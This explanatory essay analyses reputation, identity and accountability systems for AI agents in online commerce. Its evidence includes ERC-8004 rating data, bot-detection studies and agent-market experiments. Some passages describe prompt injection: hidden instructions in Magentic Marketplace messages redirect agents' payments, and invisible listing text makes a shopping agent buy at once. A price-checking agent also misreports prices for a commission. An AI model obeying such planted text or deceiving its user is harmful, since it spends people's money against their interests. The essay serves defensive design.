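People are natural to count because each has exactly one body. Some researchers have proposed "pseudonym parties", where everyone who wants a credential turns up in person at the same time. Nobody can be in two places at once, so these events meet Douceur's requirements for equal resources and simultaneous tests.

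Friedman and Resnick proposed a similar scheme in 2001, which they called once-in-a-lifetime identifiers. An intermediary would check who Ana is and give her one identifier for each kind of activity, using a blind signature to protect her privacy. Players could then treat newcomers well if they had such an identifier and distrust everyone who didn't. In the model, this restores almost full cooperation without excluding the poor.

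In 2024, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues developed this idea into personhood credentials. An issuer would give each person at most one, and the holder could use it at different websites without the websites being able to link the visits. World ID, which is already in use, photographs people's irises to check that they have not enrolled before.

A limit of one credential per issuer is weaker than one per person. If a shop accepts ten issuers, a cheat can return nine times. People can also sell or lend their credentials, so a fake identity costs whatever someone short of money will accept for theirs. But a limit that worked perfectly would be harsh. If someone hijacks Ana's agent and uses it for fraud, she may not be able to shed the bad record. An issuer could replace credentials on request, but that would also let cheats start over.

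These credentials can make ratings more reliable by limiting how many each person can give, even though, as Ramji and colleagues object, they don't measure the quality of a service. If each person can rate a seller only once, the owner of 500 agents gets one vote.

### When one person runs a thousand agents

Suppose Carla has one personhood credential and runs a thousand agents. If a shop allows only one agent per credential, she can't use the other 999 there, although she may have good reasons for running them. If the shop lets every agent use her credential as a separate customer, the credential no longer limits how many customers she can appear as.

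The shop can avoid this choice by counting differently for each purpose. For reviews, it should count Carla once, however many agents she has. For traffic, it could give her one allowance of requests to divide among her agents. For fraud, it could keep a separate record for each agent but also count serious offences against Carla's credential. Otherwise she could let one agent cheat and then delete it.

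Ramji and colleagues encountered the reverse problem in their payment records, where several agents may share one wallet and therefore a combined history. They suggest giving each agent its own key. This would make the records more accurate, but agents with bad records would also be easier to abandon unless the keys remained linked to the wallet.

Personhood credentials suit the buyers who rate a seller, but they are less useful for sellers themselves. The camera seller may be a company, which an iris scan can't verify, and one person can own several companies. If the seller's agent serves a thousand customers, a credential from one employee is very weak evidence that the company ships what it sells. Deposits and checks on the company's legal identity seem more suitable for sellers.

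Counting people also does not make their ratings independent. If a thousand buyers use agents built on the same model, one misleading listing could fool all the agents, and a thousand honest people would then submit the same wrong rating.

### Whether a copied or updated agent keeps its record

Friedman and Resnick distinguish two functions of reputation. It can signal how skilled somebody is, or it can motivate them to behave well because they have something to lose. When someone copies or changes an agent, its reputation can serve one of these functions without serving the other.

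An exact copy with the same instructions and tools is probably about as skilled as the original, so the original's record is a reasonable guide to how well the copy will perform. Whether the copy has anything to lose depends on who runs it. If the same company runs both and they share one record, a fraud by either will cost the company business. A stranger who obtains a copy has no stake in the original's good name and may give the agent dishonest instructions, so the stranger should have to start as a newcomer.

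When a company updates the model behind its agent, it still has a reputation to protect, but the new model may be worse at the work. It therefore makes sense to keep the company's record of refunds and deliveries but give less weight to old ratings of the agent's skill.

An agent's score can depend heavily on how much less weight a platform gives to reports from before a model change. Suppose a price checker has 300 good reports, changes its model and then gets five bad ones. The formula that Chard's Cairn platform uses gives a score of 0.98 if the old reports keep their full weight, so the failures barely show. If the old reports keep a tenth of their weight, the score is 0.84. If the platform deletes them, the score is 0.14, and a company with years of good work looks worse than a newcomer, which would score 0.5.

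Deleting old reports after an update would also let a company with a bad record erase it by releasing a trivial change, and would give a company with a good record a reason to delay or hide a needed repair. A platform could instead discount the good reports after an update and keep the bad ones at full weight until the new version has a good record of its own. That would be unfair to a company that had fixed the problem, so the platform might let it pay for an independent test to clear the old complaints.

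A company can sell an agent together with its record, as with agent numbers in ERC-8004. In economic work that Friedman and Resnick cite, trade in names makes a reputation a weaker signal of skill but doesn't destroy its value. The prospect of a sale can even encourage an owner to behave well until the end, because a damaged name sells for less. The buyer may not behave as well, so Ana's agent should ask a new owner for a larger deposit.

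## What tests and records of agent reputation show

Theory predicts trouble for any reputation system in which new names are free. ERC-8004, the blockchain standard for registering and rating agents, offers a way to test this because anyone can download everything people have posted under it. Xiong and colleagues collected the data from Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, from the launch in early 2026 to 13 May. Their dataset includes 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 ratings.

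There is strong evidence that buyers can't yet rely on ratings of AI agents, but the most striking figure, the share of reviewers who appear to be fake, is less certain than it looks.

### Many rated agents offer no service

To hire a registered agent, Ana's agent needs a service address from its registration file, and few agents have a file that lists one.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
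|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |

Xiong and colleagues call the agents in the second row live. That label is generous, because they checked only whether the file listed a service, not whether the service replied. Their test was strict in one respect, since they counted a file with the wrong format label as invalid. But including services listed in invalid files barely changes the results, which become 3.5%, 5.2% and 15.9%.

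Scripts created many of the registrations. On Ethereum, 446 transactions registered 15,607 agents, nearly half the total. One description of a trading agent appears word for word on 49,187 agents, almost all of them on BNB Smart Chain. Some bulk registration is innocent. An account associated with the Nookplot platform registered 6,975 agents on Base and transferred nearly all of them to different addresses, and reserving a name before using it is legitimate. The low share of live agents therefore shows that registrations are a poor measure of use, but it does not show that anyone is cheating.

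Many inactive agents have ratings. Of the 28,592 rated agents on Base, 11,800 had no registration file at the end of the study, and only 4,495 had a valid file that listed a service. Some of the others may have removed their files or may serve customers who found them elsewhere, but it is unclear what most of their reviewers were rating.

### Few ratings come with evidence of a purchase

Among ratings whose details file the researchers could retrieve, 95.4% on Ethereum, 100% on BNB Smart Chain and 98.7% on Base had neither proof of payment nor a reference to a task.

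Because this evidence is optional, honest customers may have left it out. Xiong and colleagues therefore checked whether reviewers on Base had ever made the kind of payment that x402 uses, to anyone. Only 6.2% had, and they wrote 5.1% of the ratings. The researchers call this test conservative because a payment to a different agent would count. But the test can also miss real customers, such as those who used a free service, paid in another way or paid from a second wallet.

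The ratings also measure different things. On Base, all 2,946 ratings tagged "trade" are zero, while the 732 tagged "revenues" average about 1,640. Even among ratings tagged "review" on Ethereum, some are out of 5 and others out of 100, so a 4 could be very good or terrible.

If the scores measured quality, an agent that did well on one network should usually do well on another. Xiong and colleagues found 159 agents with ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, and the correlation between their two scores was only 0.05. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all of these agents scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, which leaves little variation to compare. But scores this close together wouldn't help Ana choose a seller either.

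### How many fake ratings it takes to change a score

Suppose a seller has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, and buyers' agents trust only sellers that average at least *τ*. The seller adds *k* fake ratings of 100. The new average reaches the threshold when

(n × m + 100 × k) / (n + k) ≥ τ

Solving for *k* gives

k ≥ n × (τ − m) / (100 − τ)

A seller with four ratings averaging 80 needs four fake ratings of 100 to reach a threshold of 90. On Base, where the median fee is $0.0027 per rating, they would cost about one cent. The number of fakes needed grows in proportion to the length of the record, so a seller with 400 ratings averaging 80 would need 400, which would cost $1.08. Most agents have very few ratings, and Xiong and colleagues found that one rating of 100 was enough to lift the median agent past 90 on each network.

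One rating can be enough even against a long record, because the registry doesn't limit ratings to 100. The value that moves the average exactly to the threshold is

v = (n + 1) × τ − n × m

The seller with four ratings averaging 80 would need a fifth rating of 5 × 90 − 4 × 80 = 130 to raise its average to 90. A single rating can also wipe out a rival's average. The agent with the most ratings in the data had 1,552, averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero.

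A pre-launch draft of Ethereum's standard would have prevented this because it required every score to be between 0 and 100. The launched version allows numbers with up to 38 zeros so that people can also record things like revenue and response times.

These calculations assume that the buyer's agent averages every rating. An attacker gains nothing if the agent leaves the fake reviewers off the list it gives the registry. Xiong and colleagues reply that the services meant to identify reliable reviewers have not appeared. Some platforms, such as Helixa on Base, calculate their own scores, but these scores help only the platforms' users.

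The researchers also compare the cost of an attack with the money at stake. Among agents on Base whose payments they could trace, the median agent had received $0.70, or 259 times the cost of one fake rating. Manipulation is therefore cheap, but it may not be profitable. An attacker would gain only the extra business from a better score, and the data don't show how many buyers look at these scores.

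### How the researchers identified fake reviewers

A new wallet on a blockchain can't normally post a rating until it has some of the network's currency to pay the fee. Xiong and colleagues looked up who first sent currency to each reviewer's wallet, then who first funded that sender, and so on. They flagged reviewers whose wallets led back to the same source, even if they were on different networks.

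| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged | 73.6% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings written by flagged reviewers | 37.3% | 95.7% | 94.7% |
| Rated agents that keep at least one rating without them | 84.5% | 27.7% | 10.6% |

Across the three networks, about 5,500 of the 34,461 rated agents would keep any rating at all.

However, people with the same source of funds may have nothing else in common. A cryptocurrency exchange pays out to many customers from a small number of wallets. If Ana and Ben, who have never met, buy currency from the same exchange and send it to new wallets, those wallets have the same first funder. Tracing the money further back makes such coincidences more likely. If Ana's sister instead sends her currency that came from the exchange, Ana's wallet still leads back to the exchange.

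Xiong and colleagues exclude blockchain programs that send out money because they regard such programs as infrastructure. They do not explain how they treat exchanges, which often use ordinary wallets that this exclusion would not cover. The problem could be worst on Base, which the exchange Coinbase created and which has the highest share of flagged reviewers.

Shared funding can have other innocent explanations. An app may give each new user a few cents for fees, or a company may fund wallets for fifty agents that all buy things for its staff. Ratings from the company's agents could still be honest, but a buyer should not count them as fifty independent opinions.

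One result in the paper suggests that the test may not distinguish real customers from fake ones. According to an appendix table, flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of the ratings on Base that came with a payment proof, and the same share of those without any evidence. Xiong and colleagues take this to mean that the proofs are worthless, since reviewers can write whatever they like in that field. But they also report that 669 ratings on Base contained a payment number that led to a real transaction, and in 668 cases the money had gone to the same escrow service. The published figures are not enough to determine whether fake customers made real payments, fake customers copied the numbers from other people's public transactions, or the test flagged hundreds of real customers.

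The behavior of some flagged reviewers is better evidence. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with the same funder posted 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, and nearly three quarters of their scores were exactly 70. This group wrote about 74% of all ratings on that network, so the ratings there would be nearly useless even if every other reviewer were honest.

On Base, the researchers traced 80 wallets to one operator. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 were never used again, which looks very much like the work of a script. But the operator had funded the wallets through a program on the blockchain, and the main test excludes such funding, so it can also miss obvious fakes. The wallets' 800 ratings are less than 1% of the total on Base, and they do little to confirm that 90.6% of reviewers there are fake. That figure is best understood as the share of reviewers whose money can be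 traced to a common source.

It is also unclear what the flagged reviewers wanted. Among agents that kept some ratings, removing the flagged ratings lowered the median score by 7 points on Ethereum, which is consistent with sellers buying praise. But it raised the median by 10.3 points on BNB Smart Chain and 9.0 on Base. Sellers are unlikely to pay for ratings that lower their own scores, so reviewers on those networks may have been attacking rivals or running programs that scored every agent in the registry. The Base figure is uncertain, though, because a breakdown in the paper's appendix puts the change there at only 0.2 points.

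### Other studies of the same registry

Mafrur and Khusumanegara's *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy* (2026) examines the first 10,000 agents registered on Ethereum, using data up to 9 April from Yulin Liu's *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026). Only 67 of the agents listed a service, and 628 had a rating. One reviewer wrote 645 of the 980 ratings (65.8%), and only 18 agents had ratings from more than one reviewer.

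The study did not test for fake reviewers, but it shows a weakness that such a test can miss. A reviewer who rates hundreds of agents from one wallet uses only one identity, yet that reviewer's opinion is the entire reputation of most of those agents. The data don't show whether this reviewer was a careful tester or a script.

The sample is unusual, however, because the first 10,000 agents probably all registered on launch day, when Xiong and colleagues counted more than 13,000 registrations on Ethereum. OB-David's later count, in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, covers Ethereum up to 9 June and had similar results. About 95% of agents had no ratings, and 89% of those with ratings had only one reviewer.

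OB-David also found that registered agents rarely rated each other and that most ratings came from ordinary wallets. Agents can use ordinary wallets too, so these ratings may not all have come from people. A reader responded that agents may work together and judge each other without recording it on a blockchain. OB-David acknowledged that Ethereum's high fees probably keep much of this activity off its blockchain and that Base might be more representative.

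The most recent figures are in *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which reports 386,665 agents and 527,270 ratings on 26 networks on 3 August. BNB Smart Chain shows that a network can have many agents but few reputations, as it had 62% of the agents and only 2% of the ratings. Base had 10% of the agents and 79% of the ratings.

Comparing these totals with those from May could give a misleading growth rate. Jin and colleagues report fewer agents on Ethereum and Base than Xiong and colleagues found almost three months earlier, and fewer than half as many ratings on BNB Smart Chain. Records on a blockchain do not normally disappear, so the two studies must have counted differently. Xiong and colleagues collected the individual records, while Jin and colleagues used totals from a public registry service.

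Jin and colleagues found signs of real activity among agents that offer tools to other agents. They sampled 605 wallets linked to such agents on three networks, and 74% had sent at least one successful transaction since January. When an agent had no wallet of its own, they used its owner's, so some of this activity may be unrelated to the agent.

### Proposed repairs

Xiong and colleagues recommend several changes to the standard, and the simplest is to give each tag a fixed unit and range. If "review" always meant a score from 0 to 100, the registry could reject ratings of 130 and −155,000.

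They also suggest replacing the average with a median or a trimmed mean, which ignores extreme ratings. This would stop one absurd rating from deciding the result, but not a group of fake reviewers who give believable scores. Five fake ratings are enough to control the median when there are four honest ones, and on Base they would cost less than two cents. Limiting how often one reviewer can rate the same agent would help with cases like the one on Base where a reviewer had rated one agent 1,181 times, but an attacker could get around the limit by using more wallets.

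A stronger fix is to accept only ratings that refer to a real transaction. Xiong and colleagues suggest checking that the rated agent's registered wallet received the money before the rating appeared. As described, this check would reject nearly all the payment proofs they found on Base, because those customers had paid through the escrow service, which forwards the money to a different address. The registry would therefore have to recognise escrow payments too. Even then, a seller could pay itself and write the review.

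Other proposals would make influence expensive. Reviewers could put down a deposit and lose it if somebody successfully disputed their rating, or their ratings could count in proportion to what they had spent. Xiong and colleagues also propose limiting the combined influence of reviewers with the same funder. That would work well against the 20 reviewers on BNB Smart Chain. But unless the rule exempted exchanges, it could treat thousands of an exchange's customers as a single reviewer.

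Two designs outside the standard rely on costs or relationships that are harder to fake. *AgentValve* (2026) proposes using a trust network to decide which payments to authorise, with the same protection against fake identities as the maximum-flow method. *ERC-8259*, a draft for a separate registry, favours combining deposits, statements from trusted issuers and scores based on behaviour. It would limit how fast a record can change and require several signatures for critical updates. It also lists false threat reports as a possible attack, which could make an honest agent lose business.

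Xiong and colleagues sent their main findings to the Ethereum team behind ERC-8004 and revised their paper after the team commented. The current version still makes its recommendations for a future revision of the standard.

### Experiments with language-model agents

Records from a live registry can show that ratings are unreliable, but not how agents would use reliable ones. Researchers have studied this in games where they control the information.

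In the 2025 paper *Beyond the Tragedy of the Commons*, Siyue Ren, Wanli Fu and colleagues gave language-model agents a reputation system called RepuNet. The agents formed opinions of each other from their own dealings and from gossip, and could choose whom to keep dealing with. The system sustained cooperation in two scenarios where cooperation otherwise tended to break down. Cooperative agents formed groups and cut off those that exploited others. The agents also preferred to share positive gossip, which could be a problem in a market, where buyers most need to hear about cheats.

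Information about past behaviour doesn't help much if a model uses it poorly. In a 2024 paper on the cultural evolution of cooperation, Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had groups of 12 agents play a game in which each could give up some of its resources and the recipient would get twice as much. Before deciding, a donor could see how the recipient had recently treated others. The agents that did best in each generation survived, and new agents could learn from their strategies. With the same kind of information, groups running Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much more cooperative over ten generations than groups running Gemini 1.5 Flash, and GPT-4o did worst. All three models are now obsolete, so the ranking is weak evidence about current agents, but it is a reason to test each new model rather than assume that a reputation system will work with it.

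Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, released in November 2025, comes closer to Ana's situation. In this simulated market, agents acting for customers look for businesses such as restaurants and contractors, talk to the businesses' agents and pay for what they choose. Some runs had 100 customers and 300 businesses. The better models got customers close to the best possible outcome when the search tool gave ideal results, but did much worse when search was realistic.

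All the models tended to accept the first reasonable offer. According to the researchers, replying quickly gave a business an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as offering better quality did. A reliable record of the camera seller is no use to Ana if her agent buys from whoever answers first.

The researchers also let some businesses cheat by inventing awards, claiming large numbers of satisfied customers, or hiding instructions to the customer's agent in their messages. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attempt. Hidden instructions made GPT-4o and two smaller open models send all their payments to the dishonest business, and the smaller models also paid more to businesses that made false claims about their popularity. A reputation system therefore has to protect how the record reaches the buyer as well as the record itself, because a seller doesn't need to fake reviews in the registry if the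 agent believes the seller's own account of them.

None of these experiments can show whether reputation survives when names are easy to replace. In the cooperation games, the researchers assign each agent an identity that it keeps throughout the game, so a cheat can't come back as a newcomer and nobody can create 500 friendly reviewers. This excludes the problem that seems to have damaged the live registry. A more informative test would let sellers buy new names during the game at varying prices, to find the price at which honest trade breaks down.

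### What a good name was worth on eBay

In a field experiment published in 2006, Paul Resnick, Richard Zeckhauser, John Swanson and Kate Lockwood measured how much a good reputation earns on eBay, where the rating system works. An established seller of vintage postcards with a very good record sold matched lots under his usual name and under new names he created for the study. The goods and the person were the same, so any difference in price came mainly from the name. Buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more when he sold under his usual name.

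If the same 8.1% applied to a camera that sells for 280 euros, a seller who cheated Ana and restarted under a new name would gain 280 euros at once, then lose about 23 euros on each similar sale until the new name was established. The losses would exceed the gain after 13 sales, so a seller who planned to leave sooner would still profit from the fraud.

The postcards in the experiment were cheap, and buyers may demand a larger discount from an unknown seller when they have more to lose. The experiment also measured how people reacted to a seller's name, which a shopping agent might give far more weight or ignore. A second part of the study found no difference between what buyers would pay new sellers with one or two negative reviews and new sellers with none. Sellers with those reviews would therefore have had little reason to change their names, since a fresh start would not have raised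 the price buyers would pay.

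## Whether agents declare themselves and whether sites can tell

A seller can use an agent's record only if it knows which agent it is dealing with. Ana's shopping agent could sign its requests to the camera seller, or it could run in her browser and look much like Ana. In 2026, several research groups studied whether agents identify themselves and whether sites can recognise the ones that don't.

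### What the makers of 30 agents document

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, collected public information about 30 widely used agents up to the end of 2025. For 21 agents, they found no documented practice of telling users or anyone else the agent deals with, by default, that it is AI. Six presented themselves to websites as ordinary Chrome browsers on home or local connections. Seven published a stable User-Agent string and a range of IP addresses that sites can check. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests.

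Some of the 21 agents may still disclose what they are. The researchers read documents and did not test the agents, so they would have missed any disclosure that a company hadn't written down. Thirteen of the 30 are business platforms, which generally leave it to the customer who deploys an agent to tell people about it. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct their entries but received substantive comments on only four agents. They counted products rather than visits, and one popular agent that signs its requests could account for more traffic than ten that don't.

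Later studies give some idea of which agents sign, but not of how much agent traffic is signed. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) recorded ChatGPT Agent's signatures on visits to its test sites early in 2026. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) reported in May that Comet, Skyvern, Browser Use and Atlas did not take part in the signing scheme.

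OpenAI makes both ChatGPT Agent, which runs in a data centre, and Atlas, a browser that runs on the user's computer. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests, possibly because sites often distrust requests from data centres. An agent in Atlas already has the user's IP address and logged-in accounts, so it may have less to gain from signing.

### Recognising agents by their traces

A site can also look for signs of an agent without the agent's cooperation. Network traces include the visitor's IP address and how its software sets up an encrypted connection. Browser traces include the screen size and installed fonts. Behavioural traces come from typing, scrolling and mouse movements.

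Three studies trained software to use such traces to tell agents from people and one agent from another. Some of the results are F1 scores, which combine the share of the software's identifications that are right with the share of actual cases it finds. A perfect score is 1.

| Study | Agents | People | Best result | A harder test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 7 | 56 students | F1 of 1.00 | F1 of 0.63 on an unfamiliar task, using behaviour alone |
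| Fayolle and colleagues | 6 | The researchers, on two computers | 99.3% accuracy | 45% using only the encrypted connection |
| Kang and colleagues | 6 | 30 volunteers | 100% accuracy | F1 of just over 0.60 after three requests |

Wang and colleagues built a website where visitors booked a flight, shopped and posted in a forum, and sent each agent through it 1,000 times. Browser traces alone gave an F1 score of only 0.82, partly because three of the agents could look identical. Behaviour was much more revealing, because people moved the mouse continuously and typed at an uneven pace, while the agents' pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked. The software needed about a minute of activity to reach its best accuracy with both kinds of evidence.

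Fayolle and colleagues found that agents running in data centres often stood out by their network traces. But agents on a user's own machine shared that user's address and often set up connections just as an ordinary browser would, so the researchers had to rely on browser traces. Behaviour mattered more in the third study, *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), where the Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents had almost identical network traces.

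Defences that sites already use did less well. When Wang and colleagues turned on Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots, six of the seven agents still completed the tasks. The controls fully blocked only Manus. It is on Cloudflare's list of Verified bots, so Cloudflare probably recognised it because it identifies itself. The test did not cover Cloudflare's paid products. Fayolle and colleagues tried a range of common defences, including puzzles meant to stop bots, and two agents got past all of them.

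### New agents and unusual people

None of the three studies tested its software on an agent missing from the training data. The high scores therefore show that a site can tell which of several familiar agents is visiting, but not that it would recognise a new one. Kang and colleagues didn't test new versions of the same agents either, and expect accuracy to fall as agents change.

Wang and colleagues came closest to such a test by training the software on two tasks and testing it on the third. Using behaviour alone, it scored between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser traces raised this to between 0.93 and 0.97, but the software had already been trained on the same agents running on the same computers. Software used by a camera shop would encounter unfamiliar agents as well as a different website.

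The people in these studies were not very varied. Fayolle and colleagues made the human visits themselves. Kang and colleagues had volunteers use a researcher's laptop to protect their privacy, so the software could have learned to recognise the laptop. To check, they removed the traces most closely tied to a device, and the combined accuracy stayed at 100%. This suggests the software wasn't relying on the laptop, but the test included only 30 people. Someone who uses a screen reader or only a keyboard may not move a mouse at all and could easily look like an agent.

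A detector that makes no mistakes on 56 people could still have a true error rate of about 5%. Even an error rate this low would be a problem for a shop. Suppose a shop gets 10,000 visits, 500 of them from agents. If the detector caught every agent but mistook 5% of people for agents, blocking everyone it flagged would turn away 500 agents and 475 people.

Detection also can't establish whether Ana gave the agent permission. A site might reasonably use a detector's result to decide when to ask for confirmation, but not as the only reason to cancel an order.

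### Proof that a language model takes part

Some services welcome agents but want to keep out simple scripts, which can send thousands of junk requests at almost no cost. *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, October 2026) proposes checking whether a language model is taking part in the interaction. The test resembles the puzzles sites use to keep out bots, but is meant to let agents in.

1. The service keeps a private collection of story templates and matching questions.
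2. It fills a template with random names and values, and calculates the correct answer from them.
3. It sends the visitor the finished text, about 800 words long, and the question.
4. It compares the visitor's reply with the answer it calculated.

The task might be to read about deliveries to several warehouses and work out which one has the most cameras left. A language model can usually do this, while a script that looks for matching words usually can't. Xu and Li gave 100 such questions to eight models, which together answered 96.5% correctly. Two simple scripts answered 21% and 4% correctly. A model used an average of 1,647 tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, per question.

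A script that is right 21% of the time needs only about five attempts to pass, so the service has to limit attempts or ask several questions. If it required three correct answers in a row and the answers were independent, that script would pass about 1% of the time. But a model with average accuracy would fail about 10% of the time and would use almost 5,000 tokens on the check.

Proof of agentness shows that a model probably answered the question, but not whose model it was or whom it was working for, so a fraudster's agent would pass as easily as Ana's. A patient person would also pass, since the questions only require careful reading. Verifying a name is a different check. A signature shows that somebody holding the operator's key signed a request, but the key holder could be running a script with no language model.

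Passing the test once also doesn't prove that a model makes every later request. As Xu and Li acknowledge, a client could use a model to pass the test and then switch to a script. If one pass allowed 1,000 further requests, the test would add less than two tokens per request. More frequent tests would force abusers to use more tokens, but would also slow down honest agents.

Xu and Li also tried to recognise agents without a test, by observing visits to a shopping site. Four types of software averaged 95.8% accuracy at sorting visitors into people, scripts and agents on a shopping task that was new to the software. The only mistakes mixed up scripts and agents. But the evaluation included 24 human visits, made by four people, and the agents again came from systems that were not new to the software.

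### What declaring can cost an agent

de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026), in *Get In, Decide, Prove*, looked at the problem from the shop's side. In late September, they visited an airline, a resort, a hotel and a subscription service with automated programs that gave their name and operator. Three of the four refused these programs at the pages with offers. The researchers then visited the same three with an AI assistant operating a person's ordinary browser, with the person present and approving each step. It could read all three sites.

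The researchers warn against concluding that the declared programs were blocked because they declared themselves. The two kinds of visit differed in other ways, including the device used and whether a person was present. The researchers sent no undeclared program for comparison, so they can't rule out that the sites would have blocked any automated visitor. The declared programs also used a name that the sites had probably never seen, had no signature, and were not registered with any bot-management service. A better experiment would send the same browser to each site undeclared, then with a name, and then with a name and a signature.

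Four large companies are also a poor guide to the web as a whole. When the researchers tried the home pages of 555 businesses, 70.5% were readable to both kinds of declared program and 18.9% to neither. The share readable to neither was higher among retailers (29%) and travel sites (43%), where agents have the most to buy, although the sample included only 35 travel sites. Some sites may also be stricter on the pages where people place orders.

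An operator may be wary of declaring its agent even without proof that declaring causes refusals. Amazon has blocked agents by name, and Perplexity declined to send the name that would have let Amazon block its Assistant. An operator that expects to be blocked also expects to lose sales by declaring, while most of the benefit goes to the site.

### What would make declaring worthwhile

Suppose an operator earns 5 euros for each completed purchase. Out of 100 attempts, its agent completes 95 when it looks like an ordinary customer and 80 when it declares itself. Declaring then costs the operator 75 euros. The operator would break even if declaring brought other benefits worth about 94 cents for each of the 80 purchases. If sites caught five of every 100 hidden attempts, a penalty of 15 euros for each one caught would also cancel the advantage of hiding.

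These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that detection doesn't have to be very good to change an operator's decision, as long as the penalty falls on the operator. If a shop closes the customer's account instead, Ana is penalized for her operator's choice, and anyone the detector mistakes for an agent is penalized too.

Better access is probably the most natural reward for agents that declare themselves. A shop could, for example, give them a binding total price. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues checked 330 merchants, mostly retailers, and could determine the full price, including tax and shipping, from the published pages of only 18. The true number is probably higher, because an audit found that their automatic rules often missed terms that the pages did state. Still, an agent with a 300-euro limit would benefit from a reliable total before it reaches the checkout. One shop can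 do little to change an operator's policy, but a large platform or payment network could have more influence.

Lower fees could also encourage agents to declare themselves, if declared agents caused fewer disputes and payment companies shared the savings. At present, declaring can instead increase what an agent pays. Cloudflare lets sites charge AI crawlers for access, but as Wang and colleagues point out, a site has to detect a bot before it can bill it. If shops charged agents in the same way, an agent that declared itself would pay a fee that a hidden one avoided.

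The law could require agents to identify themselves even where disclosure isn't profitable. PYMNTS's *Why It's Time to Know Your Agent* describes a policy note that urges regulators to require financial bots to have verifiable identities linked to legal entities. Such a rule would have most effect on established companies, which have money and licences to lose. It would do little to stop fraudsters who already break the law, and regulators would still need a way to find agents that don't comply.

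### Limiting the action when nobody can tell

*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, August 2026), a briefing for public services and established businesses, recommends preparing for two futures. In the cooperative one, agents declare themselves, and a service checks who runs them and what their users allowed. In the "messier" one, many agents look just like their users, so a service should treat a logged-in session as evidence that someone controls the account, but not that a person is clicking.

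For the second case, Loosemore proposes limiting consequential actions, whoever performs them. The camera seller could apply the four main measures as follows.

| Measure | In Ana's purchase | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A cap | Her account can spend at most 300 euros a day | The agent wastes the whole 300 euros |
| Fresh confirmation | The shop asks Ana on her phone before accepting an unusual order | The agent can read and answer her messages |
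| A receipt | Ana gets a record of the item, the price and the time | She reads it after the parcel has left |
| A way to undo | She can cancel free of charge until the camera ships | She notices the mistake after delivery |

The measures work best together. If Ana reads her receipts every two days, the daily cap limits her loss at this shop to about 600 euros before she can step in. Confirmation adds protection only if it reaches her through a channel the agent doesn't control, which is hard to guarantee when an agent operates her phone. The shop also can't ask for confirmation on every order without annoying its customers.

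Some actions are much harder to reverse than buying a camera. A shop can refund 280 euros, but if an agent sends a medical record by mistake, nobody can undo the disclosure once the recipient has read it. Services have to rely more on confirmation before actions like that.

These limits also affect the incentive to declare. A flowchart in Loosemore's briefing has the rule "No signature, no entry" for requests from agents. If a service applied that rule but had no limits on ordinary accounts, an agent without a signature could come in through its user's browser. An agent gains much less by hiding when the same limits apply to everyone. The service could then offer higher caps or fewer interruptions to agents that show a signed permission, which would give honest operators a reason to declare.

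Limits on each action do little to control total volume. Loosemore reports that objections to property-tax valuations in one Dutch municipality rose by 400% after a company launched an AI platform for filing them. The platform was not an independent agent roaming the web, but such agents could make these surges more common. A cap of one objection per household wouldn't solve the problem, because each household may be entitled to the one it files.

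## Whether identification makes someone answerable for harm

Spending caps and confirmations limit how much an agent can cost Ana, but some purchases will still go wrong. She will then want someone to explain what happened, stop the agent or refund her money. Knowing which agent bought the camera is only part of what she needs, though many supporters of identification expect it to make someone answerable in these ways.

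### From the act to someone who can pay

For Ana to get her money back, five things have to be true. Each can fail separately.

| What has to be true | What helps | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| A record of the act exists | AP2's signed receipts, audit records | The agent clicks "buy" in Ana's browser, and the shop's log shows only Ana |
| The record names the agent | Signed web requests, certificates for running copies | Thousands of copies sign under one web address |
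| The agent's name leads to a person or company | GLEIF's company credentials, KYA-OS | Somebody registered the address under a false name |
| That party is legally responsible | Contracts, liability law | The operator's terms exclude bad purchases |
| That party can pay | Deposits, insurance | The operator has no money |

None of the identity schemes makes anyone legally responsible. A credential can help prove that a company runs the agent, but contracts and the law determine whether the company owes anything to someone the agent harms.

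Suppose each of the five conditions holds in nine cases out of ten, independently of the others. All five then hold in only 59% of cases (0.9⁵), so a claim for 280 euros is worth about 165 euros on average. Ana would sensibly drop it if the fees and the value of her time came to more than that. Perfect identification would make the second and third conditions in the table certain, which would raise the chance of all five holding to 73%.

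Stopping an agent takes less. A shop can block one without knowing who runs it, although the agent can then carry on elsewhere.

### Three bad purchases with valid credentials

Suppose Ana wants a used camera that fits her old lenses. She gives her agent permission to spend up to 300 euros on photographic equipment. Her purchase could go wrong in at least three ways:

- **The agent misreads her instructions.** It pays 280 euros for a good camera that doesn't fit her lenses.
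- **A web page hijacks the agent.** A listing contains text that people can't see, telling AI agents that this camera fits every lens and that they must buy it at once. The agent obeys.
- **The price checker cheats.** It reports that 280 euros is a fair price, although similar cameras sell for 190, because its operator takes a commission from the seller.

Each time, the agent holds the right key, the permission is still valid, the price is under the limit and the item is photographic equipment, so the payment provider has no reason to refuse.

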